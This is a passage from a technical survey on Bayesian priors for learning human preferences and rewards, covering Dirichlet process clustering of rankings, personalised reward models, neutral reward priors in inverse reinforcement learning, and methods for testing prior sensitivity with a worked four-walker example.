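Random guessing would identify the correct group 25% of the time on UltraFeedback and 8% on Persona, so the Bradley–Terry mixtures learned almost nothing about the UltraFeedback groups. Without the generated answers, MoPLEx still ordered 70.7% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 65.5% for a single-group version. Four answers and four groups are well inside the range where the theorem allows failure, so mixtures can be useful there even without a guarantee.

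These results are weaker evidence about real populations. Li and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct number of groups and kept only UltraFeedback rankings on which the criteria disagreed. MoPLEx also assigns each ranking to a group separately, so it does not use the links between one person's answers that would separate the two towns.

### A Dirichlet process over rankings

Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, assign whole people to clusters and infer how many clusters there are. Their model has no reward function. Each cluster has a consensus ranking ρ of n items, and a member's own ranking R has probability proportional to

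exp(−(s/n) × d(R, ρ)).

Here d is the distance between two rankings, for instance the total number of places the items move, and s controls how closely members follow the consensus. This is the Mallows model from 1957. The clusters share a Dirichlet process prior, whose base measure makes every consensus ranking equally likely and gives s an exponential distribution with an upper limit.

The sampler works much like Choi and Kim's, but the weight on a new cluster is simpler to compute. Averaged over this base measure, every complete ranking has probability 1/n!, so the weight is exactly α/n! and needs no approximation. Most people rank only some of the items or compare only a few pairs. The sampler fills in the rest of each person's ranking at random, keeping it consistent with their answers and favouring rankings close to their cluster's consensus.

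Zuccato and colleagues set α by hand to a very low value. In simulations with 100 people they used α = 0.025, which gives a single cluster a prior probability of 88% and exactly three clusters less than 1%. The data came from three groups, and the method found three in 28 of 30 data sets when people listed about eight favourites, and in 26 of 30 when they answered about 30 comparisons. The usual alternative is to fit mixtures of several sizes and look for a bend in a plot of the errors. It found three groups in 17 of the data sets with favourites and 10 of those with comparisons. A comparison with a mixture that has a prior on the number of components would have been more informative, because reading a bend by eye is a weak baseline.

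Zuccato and colleagues then used a subset of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with 206 people and 50 films. With α = 0.007, the prior probability of a single cluster is 96%, yet the posterior gave two clusters a probability of about 98%. One cluster had 124 people, with an average age of 32 and about 30% women, and the other had 82, with an average age of 26 and about 12% women. The plot for finite mixtures was ambiguous, with two, six and eight clusters all looking reasonable. The division into two was also less clear-cut than the 98% suggests. The standard method for choosing one representative clustering did not find two meaningful groups, so they used two simpler methods, which disagreed about eight people.

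### A tie in prediction

Zuccato and colleagues held out one comparison per person before fitting the models. The Dirichlet process model and a finite mixture with two components both gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.68, with medians of 0.71 and 0.70 respectively.

The tie is unsurprising, since both models found two groups and a similar consensus within each. Their priors differ mainly over people who fit neither group. The finite mixture assigns zero probability to the next person belonging to a third group, and the Dirichlet process assigns about 1 in 29,000. Even with α = 1, the probability would be only 1 in 207. A test with one question for each of 206 people can't distinguish such priors, because they differ on almost none of those people.

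Testing predictions can still rule out a bad prior, such as one that forces everybody into a group that fits most of them poorly. But two priors with the same average accuracy may treat unusual people differently. To compare priors on this, a researcher would need to measure accuracy for unusual people separately, with enough answers from each to know that they are unusual. The MovieLens test also left out a model with a single group, so it doesn't show that dividing people into groups improved the predictions.

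### A newcomer with unusual values

Suppose a new person has unusual values and has answered only a few questions. Under the Dirichlet process model, the rich-get-richer rule sets the prior odds that they belong to the larger MovieLens cluster rather than a new one at about 17,700 to 1. Suppose also that members of that cluster give the usual answer 80% of the time, while the newcomer always gives the opposite answer. If the questions are independent, each of the newcomer's answers favours a new cluster by a factor of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so it takes 11 answers before a new cluster becomes more likely. With enough answers the model can identify anyone's unusual values, but until then it treats the newcomer's answers as noise from a member of the majority cluster.

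MiCRo fixes the number of groups at K and learns one reward function for each from anonymous comparisons, with a penalty that pulls the groups' weights towards equality. It then adapts the weights to a user's context by multiplying each one by a power of the probability that its reward function gave to the observed answers. To predict a new person's choices, it takes the weighted average of the K predictions. If all K reward functions give A at least a 60% chance of beating B, the model does too, even for a person who always picks B.

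Poddar and colleagues describe each user by a list of hidden numbers, z, instead of assigning users to groups. The reward depends on both the answer and z. A neural network takes a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution for z, which a penalty during training keeps close to a prior. On a version of UltraFeedback with two simulated users, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty, a small model trained this way predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a single Bradley–Terry reward. With four simulated users, the figures were 61% and 53%.

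A normal prior on z assumes that most people are near the centre and that values vary smoothly. Suppose someone is three standard deviations from the centre, and each answer is as informative as a measurement of z with noise variance 4. The estimate is then 1.5 after four answers and 2.7 after 36. More answers reduce the pull towards the centre, but Poddar and colleagues expect users to answer only two to eight questions. Their network also learned to interpret answers from the users in its training data, so the estimate may not improve even this gradually for someone unlike all of them.

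Comparisons don't reveal whether one user's unit of reward is worth more than another's, and the learned reward scales varied widely between users. Poddar and colleagues therefore tried replacing each reward with a one-person Borda count, the probability that the user would prefer that option to a random alternative. This makes training more stable but assumes that mild and intense preferences with the same ordering deserve similar weight.

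Other methods use a person's earlier answers to adapt a model's predictions to that person without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to do this with simulated people. Its accuracy was 92.5% for new people from the training population and 69.4% for people from a different one. Adding how long each person took to decide raised accuracy for the different population to 87.5%. Quick decisions tend to indicate strong preferences. The benefit was smaller for real food choices by 42 people, where accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% after 16 examples.

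Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with one linear layer, learning from yes-or-no answers, retains some error for some people even with unlimited answers. This is narrower than their conclusion that adapting to unseen people from such answers alone is "fundamentally impossible". In their set-up, logistic regression on one person's answers would recover that person's reward weights, given enough varied questions. The limitation therefore lies in the learner, because training on a population gives it an unstated prior that more answers don't fully correct.

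Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, specify a prior, but it concerns a single comparison. Before the model sees any examples, every probability that one answer beats another is equally likely. A penalty during training keeps the model from becoming certain, and it weakens as the number of examples grows. At their preferred setting, the ideal probability for the winning answer is 92% with one example and 99.8% with 64. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose from 60.5% to 70.8% over the same range.

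This prior doesn't specify which values people hold or how those values fit together. With few examples, the model guesses an unusual person's preferences from its original training data, but with many it can learn almost any preference the examples show. A method that adapts well to unusual values will also adapt to values that its developers want to exclude. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels so that the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model adopted the reversed preference in up to 89% of cases.

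### What pooling buys and who pays

Without pooling, a learner can infer little from a few of one person's answers. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 256 kinds of people, while the signs of 16 reward weights alone allow 65,536. Suppose a town has two equally common types of people, who give opposite answers to every question and are each 80% reliable. Eight answers then identify a person's type 97% of the time, and the learner can predict their answers to hundreds of questions it never asked. Developers who refuse to pool must either ask every user far more questions or use one reward for everybody, which also pools preferences, but more crudely.

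The same calculation shows how pooling can get an unusual person's values wrong. Suppose a third kind of person agrees with the first type on six of the eight questions and with the second type on two. The odds in favour of the first type are 4⁴, or 256 to 1, so the learner infers the rest of this person's values, with high confidence, from people who don't share them. If such people make up 2% of the town, getting all their answers wrong lowers average accuracy by at most two percentage points. The errors fall mainly on unusual people who have said little. In the simulations by Zuccato and colleagues, too, the people the model put in the wrong cluster were mostly those with the fewest recorded preferences.

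Some of the harm comes from how developers collect the data. They can record which answers came from the same person, ask that person linked questions and let people abstain, all of which takes much less work than getting a full ranking from everybody. This would separate the two towns and might also reveal a third type. It would not help someone who has answered eight questions and would disagree with everyone else only on the ninth.

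## Whether a prior over rewards can be neutral, and how to test one

When the data don't settle a question, as with someone who would disagree with everyone else only on the ninth question, the prior determines the answer. A researcher who knows nothing about that person might want a neutral prior. Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual candidate, a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1, is not neutral because it makes some policies more probable than others.

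### How a uniform prior favours some policies

Suppose a walker can follow one of three loops forever. Two of the loops have one stop each, and the third has two. The rewards of the four stops are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and the walker chooses the loop with the highest long-run average reward.

The average on a one-stop loop is just that stop's reward, so it is uniform. The average of two rewards tends to lie nearer zero, which makes the two-stop loop less likely to be the best or the worst. Let M be its average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each one-stop loop is worse with probability M, so

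P(two-stop loop is best) = E[M²] = 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24, or about 0.292.

Each one-stop loop is best with probability 17/48, or about 0.354. The bias is small here, but with nine one-stop loops and one ten-stop loop, the long loop is best only 0.5% of the time, compared with 10% under an even split.

Lazzati and Metelli call a prior unbiased if every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal under it. Their smallest example of a uniform prior that is biased has two states. In the first, the person can stay or move to the second, and in the second there are two ways of staying. When γ is close to 1, the two policies that stay in the first state each have probability 1/6, and the two that move each have probability 1/3. Staying in the first state is less likely to be best because the second offers two chances of a high reward. If rewards depend only on the state, some policies can have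 probability zero. For example, switching forever between two states, when staying is possible, is optimal only if their rewards are equal.

The bias also affects noisy experts. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and β is 1. The log-odds of the two actions then equal the difference between their rewards. The prior limits this difference to 2, so it rules out any expert who takes either action more than 88% of the time.

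It is debatable whether "bias" is the right word. If the rewards of different stops really are independent, a long tour really is less likely to be the best one, and the prior is right to expect that. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that for optimal experts the effect averages out over environments with uniformly random transitions. So the uniform prior does not favour particular actions in general. It favours whatever the layout of a particular environment makes likely to pay. (For noisy experts the effect does not always average out.)

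### Bounding values instead of rewards

Lazzati and Metelli's repair replaces the limits on rewards with limits on values and advantages. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward from state s under the best policy, and the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is zero for a best action and negative for a worse one. Every reward function can be written as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′) + A(s, a),

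where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. Choosing V and A freely within fixed limits, instead of r, nearly gives each policy the same volume of rewards. One distortion remains, because the change from V and A to r stretches volume by the factor |det(I − γP)|, where P holds the transition probabilities under the policy. Lazzati and Metelli multiply the limit on V by this determinant to the power −1/S, for S states, and the factor cancels exactly. For Boltzmann-rational experts the stretching is the same for every policy, so no correction is necessary.

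The repaired prior also gives a simple formula for the average reward in the feasible set. Once the policy is known, behaviour fixes the advantages of a Boltzmann-rational expert, and V ranges symmetrically around zero. V therefore averages out, leaving only the advantages. If the expert visits every state, the average reward is, apart from scale,

r(s, a) = log[π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s)].

For an optimal expert, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state, 0 for the other actions in that state, and 1/A for every action in an unvisited state, where A is now the number of actions. A learner can estimate these rewards by counting, without a sampler or a model of the transitions. If the expert visits 20 states, each of which appears in at least a tenth of trajectories, the learner recovers the average reward exactly from 60 trajectories with 95% probability.

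Giving every policy equal weight still requires choosing which quantity to make uniform. With one state and two actions, the repaired prior makes the log-odds uniform, but a prior that makes the choice probability uniform could also be called neutral. If the limit on advantages is 5 and β is 1, the first prior implies that 56% of people take one of the two actions more than 90% of the time, while the second implies 20%.

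The weights on policies also matter less than the argument suggests. Once the observer knows that the walker takes the two-stop loop, the prior probability of 0.292 for that loop no longer matters, but the way the prior spreads probability among the rewards that make the loop best still does. Lazzati and Metelli's appendix supports this. When they give different policies different weights, the average reward for an optimal expert changes only in unvisited states. The prior odds between policies matter more when the record is too short to identify the policy. With the ten loops above, an observer would need evidence favoring the long loop by about 21 to 1 to consider it as probable as any one of the others.

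### A different environment

The repaired prior depends on the environment in which the expert acted, and it may not be neutral in another one. For example, we can make each of the three loops equally likely to be best by drawing all three averages uniformly from [−1, 1]. If we then draw h from the same range and give the stops on the two-stop loop rewards of h above and h below its average, those two rewards vary more than the others.

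Suppose the council splits the two-stop loop into two one-stop loops. Under the repaired prior, each new loop is best with probability 0.286, and each unchanged loop with probability 0.214. The original uniform prior, which was biased before the change, gives each of the four loops a probability of 0.25.

Lazzati and Metelli prove the same point with an example that has two states and two actions. In the original environment, both actions keep the agent in the first state. In the new environment, the second action moves it to the other state. If the limit on advantages is 2 and γ is close to 1, the prior that was neutral in the original environment gives staying a probability of 1/3 and leaving 2/3 in the new one.

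The second limit is that planning with the average reward can amount to repeating the expert's most frequent actions, even after the environment changes. For the walker who took the park on eight mornings out of ten, the average reward is 0 for turning towards the park and log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, for turning towards the street. These values are attached to the turns themselves, so if roadworks swap the routes and the old turning for the park now leads to the street, the learner still takes it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the expert is Boltzmann-rational and visits every state, then in any new environment without extra constraints the best plan under the average reward repeats the expert's most frequent action in each state. The same holds for a deterministic optimal expert.

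In the simulations, an expert on a 10 × 10 grid moved right for a few steps and stopped. The new environment reversed the arrows, so pressing "right" moved the agent left. The learned policy closely resembled one designed to match how often the expert used each action in each state. That policy is correct if the expert liked pressing "right", but not if the expert wanted to reach a particular square.

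Lazzati and Metelli use their prior to average over the feasible set when nothing else is known, and they do not claim that people's rewards follow it. Kim and colleagues use a related idea to choose among the rewards that fit imperfect demonstrators. Lazzati and Metelli note that Fu, Luo and Levine earlier considered a very similar reward, log π(a | s), and found that it could fail in new environments.

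### Why neutrality and generalisation conflict

If a prior makes every deterministic policy equally likely, observing a person's choices in some states can't help predict their choices in others, because the choices are independent. Watching someone at 99 street corners doesn't help predict which way they will turn at the hundredth. This is why the average reward for an optimal expert is 1/A for every action in an unvisited state.

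A learner with the biased prior still learns something from the walker's behavior. Under the original uniform prior, once the learner sees the walker choose the two-stop loop, each stop on that loop has an expected reward of 0.29, and each of the other two has −0.36. If the council splits the loop, the learner sends the walker to one of the two stops they used to visit, which is a reasonable guess.

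A Gaussian process makes policies that treat similar places alike more probable from the start, which is why it can predict anything about a new street. A prior that is neutral in a weaker sense can still generalise. The uniform prior, for example, favours no action on average over random environments, but it can generalise within each one. So a researcher who wants a reward function that transfers has to accept some bias, and it is useful to ask which of the learner's results depend on it.

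### Simulating behaviour from the prior

The easiest way to test a prior is prior predictive simulation, which needs no data. It involves drawing reward functions from the prior, solving for the behaviour each one produces, and examining the results. This reveals priors that look harmless as distributions over numbers but imply that people behave strangely.

For example, suppose the park and the street have independent standard normal rewards, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. About 8% of simulated walkers take one of the routes more than 90% of the time. A researcher who wants to assume less might raise the standard deviation of each reward from 1 to 10, but this increases the share to 86%. The vaguer prior on rewards therefore makes a strong assumption about behavior, that most walkers almost always take the same route. For a population model, the same simulation shows how many types of people the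 prior implies and how large the biggest type is.

Each draw requires solving one planning problem, which takes very little computation for the walker but a lot in a large environment. The test also can't distinguish two priors that predict the same behaviour. Simulating several environments helps tell them apart, and the researcher should include the ones where the assistant will work.

A related test compares the prior with what learning has produced on other tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, trained networks to predict Q-values in 18 environments and found that the weights had heavier tails than the usual normal prior. A Laplace distribution fitted them better, and using it as the prior improved performance. Their Bayesian agents also did better when they artificially sharpened the posterior, which should not help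 if the model is right. But the assumed distribution of prediction errors was wrong as well, so they could not infer from this improvement alone which part of the model was wrong.

For rewards, the comparison needs people whose rewards are already known. If the researcher inferred those rewards with the same prior, the comparison is partly circular.

### Refitting with other priors

The most direct test is to refit the model under different priors and see which conclusions change. For a Dirichlet or Pitman–Yor model, this means varying α, d, and the centre and width of G₀. For a Gaussian process, it means varying the kernel, the length scales and the prior mean.

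Which predictions a researcher compares matters as much as which priors. In the earlier back-lane example, changing the feature weights raised the lane's predicted reward from 0.57 to 1.00 but left the predicted rewards for the park and the street unchanged. A researcher should therefore compare predictions for the places and people the assistant will encounter.

Refitting can detect effects of any size, including sudden ones, but each new prior requires a full run. With a sampler, each prior needs several runs to avoid relying on a single seed, as the 2026 tests of α in objectworld did. Refitting also tests only the priors that someone thought to try.

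### Local sensitivity

Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, showed how to avoid most of the refitting. They fit the model by variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. That distribution changes smoothly with the prior, and solving one system of linear equations gives its rate of change. The researcher can then use this rate to extrapolate to other values of α almost instantly.

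The method can also examine the shape of the stick-breaking distribution, which researchers usually choose because it is convenient. Giordano and colleagues multiply the density of each break v by exp(φ(v)), where φ is any function that stays between −δ and δ. The predicted change in a conclusion is

∫ Ψ(v)φ(v) dv,

where Ψ, the influence function, shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior at each size of break. The most damaging choice of φ is δ wherever Ψ is positive and −δ wherever it is negative. So the researcher doesn't have to guess which alternative priors to try.

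One test clustered measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. As the prior's parameter α rose from 0.1 to 4, the number of clusters expected before seeing the data rose from 1.5 to 15. The choice of α had little effect on the number inferred in the sample, which stayed close to 3, but it did affect the number predicted for another 150 flowers, which ranged from 3.0 to 5.6.

In a genetic study of 155 Taita thrushes, the worst-case change of prior nearly halved the estimated ancestry that one group of birds shared with another population. The estimate of a second group's mixed ancestry was more robust. Refitting after a change of prior took 5 to 10 seconds, while solving the equations took less than half a second.

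The approximation also failed in some cases on the thrush data. For one bird, refitting greatly increased a population's share, but the linear approximation did not predict the increase. For another group, the approximation predicted a larger change than refitting produced. Giordano and colleagues still found the influence function useful for choosing which priors to refit.

Their method changes every stick break in the same way, so it doesn't directly cover the discount parameter d, which affects later breaks differently from earlier ones. Their experiments also didn't vary the base measure. *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (Rejoinder)* (2023) discusses whether similar sensitivity measures could cover other parameters, conclusions and approximation methods.

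Most Dirichlet process models in IRL use samplers, and for these the derivative is a covariance. The restaurant rule gives a seating plan with K clusters a probability proportional to α^K, so for any conclusion g that is a posterior average,

change in g per unit of log α = Cov(g, K | data).

The sampler's existing output is enough to estimate this, though with some noise. The covariance describes only small changes in α, and it cannot be used to check whether the sampler missed part of the posterior.

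### Sets of priors and worst-case planning

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a set of priors and reports the range of answers. In the earlier example, the observer can see the rewards of 1,000 people, 900 of whom prefer the park. Under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, the estimated share for the whole town lies between 89.9% and 90.0% for every possible G₀. Under a Pitman–Yor process with α = 1, d = 0.5 and no two rewards alike, it can lie anywhere from 45% to 95%, depending on G₀. The width of each range equals the weight G₀ still has in the estimate after the data are included.

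When the best action is the same for every prior in the set, the researcher does not need to settle which prior is right. When the best action differs between priors, the assistant has a reason to ask a question before acting. Finding the extremes over a large set is computationally infeasible for most models. The researcher must also choose the set. A very broad set gives a range too wide to be useful, and a set in which every prior omits a relevant feature gives a narrow range around the wrong answer.

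Worst-case planning uses the feasible set of rewards instead of a prior. In Lazzati and Metelli's version, the learner picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret over that set, where regret is the value lost compared with the best policy under the same reward. This avoids one difficulty of earlier cautious planners, because adding a constant to a candidate reward doesn't change any regret when all routes take equally long.

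The rule still needs limits on the rewards. Suppose behaviour has shown that the park is worth exactly 1 more than the street, and a canal path has a known reward of 0.5. If rewards lie between −1 and 2, the park is worth between 0 and 2. Choosing the park could lose at most 0.5 and choosing the canal could lose up to 1.5, so the learner picks the park. If rewards lie between −2 and 1, the two losses swap and the learner picks the canal. Without limits, both choices risk an infinite loss. For a choice between two routes, the rule compares the canal's reward with the midpoint of the park's possible rewards, so the midpoint plays the same role as a prior mean.

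Worst-case planning shows how badly a plan could go within the stated limits, which an average doesn't show. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the calculation is hard in general, and that it is unclear what bias a particular set of limits introduces. Worst-case planning also ignores how plausible each reward is, so one implausible reward can determine the plan.

### An audit of four walkers

A small model shows how these tests work together. Four people have each walked to work on ten mornings. Three of them each went through the park eight times, and the fourth did so twice. The model is a Dirichlet process with α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9.

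Under the base measure G₀, the gap between the rewards of the park and the street is independent of their sum. The gap has a logistic distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 2, which makes every probability of taking the park equally likely. The sum also has mean zero. There are only 15 ways to seat four people, so the posterior can be calculated exactly, without sampling.

The first step is to simulate from the prior, and none of the results look absurd. Before any data, the expected number of types among the four is 2.1, and there is a 25% chance that all of them share one reward function. A fifth of simulated walkers take the same route more than 90% of the time.

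Given the data, the most probable arrangement (58%) groups the three park-goers together and puts the fourth person apart. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the prior at a time. The fourth column gives the expected reward of the park for each of the three park-goers. The last column gives the probability of the records under each prior, relative to the first row.

| Change to the prior | Expected types | Fifth walker takes the park | Reward of the park | Probability of the data |
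|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 61% | 0.71 | 1 |
| α = 0.1 | 1.84 | 64% | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| α = 5 | 3.14 | 56% | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| d = 0.5 | 2.98 | 58% | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| Gap under G₀ has a standard deviation of 16 | 2.08 | 62% | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| G₀ expects new people to take the park 25% of the time | 2.09 | 53% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the rewards has mean −1 | 2.40 | 61% | 0.21 | 1 |

The estimated number of types depends heavily on the prior. With α = 5, the expected number was 3.2 before the data and 3.1 afterwards. The records are almost equally probable under α = 1, α = 5 and d = 0.5, so they can't be used to choose between these settings. A researcher should not report a number of types from these four people. The forecast for a fifth walker varies less with these settings and depends mainly on where G₀ is centred.

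The data are about 17 times less probable under the very wide G₀, which counts against it. Simulation would have shown the problem earlier, because 81% of walkers drawn from that prior take one route more than 90% of the time.

Local sensitivity is only sometimes a good guide to larger changes in α. At α = 1, the expected number of types rises by 0.36 per unit of log α. Extrapolating to α = 5 gives 2.98, reasonably close to the true 3.14. For the park's reward, the derivative is only 0.002 because the reward is near its peak at α = 1. This wrongly suggests that α is irrelevant, since refitting with α = 0.1 lowers the reward from 0.71 to 0.64.

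Suppose the canal path opens, with a known reward of 0.5. An assistant that maximizes expected reward sends the three park-goers through the park in every row except the last, where it sends them along the canal. The last row matches the first on the number of types, the forecast and the probability of the data, because the walks carry no information about the sum of the two rewards. If the researcher had varied only α and d, or had judged the priors by how well they predicted walks, she would have judged this decision safe.

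A set of priors that lets the mean of the sum range from −1 to 1 gives the park an expected reward between 0.21 and 1.21. The canal's expected reward of 0.5 falls inside that range, so the decision is open. To settle it, the observer has to watch the park-goers choose between the park and the canal, or ask them.

No row of the table tests the features themselves, so every version of the model would treat a dislike of unrecorded dogs as noise.
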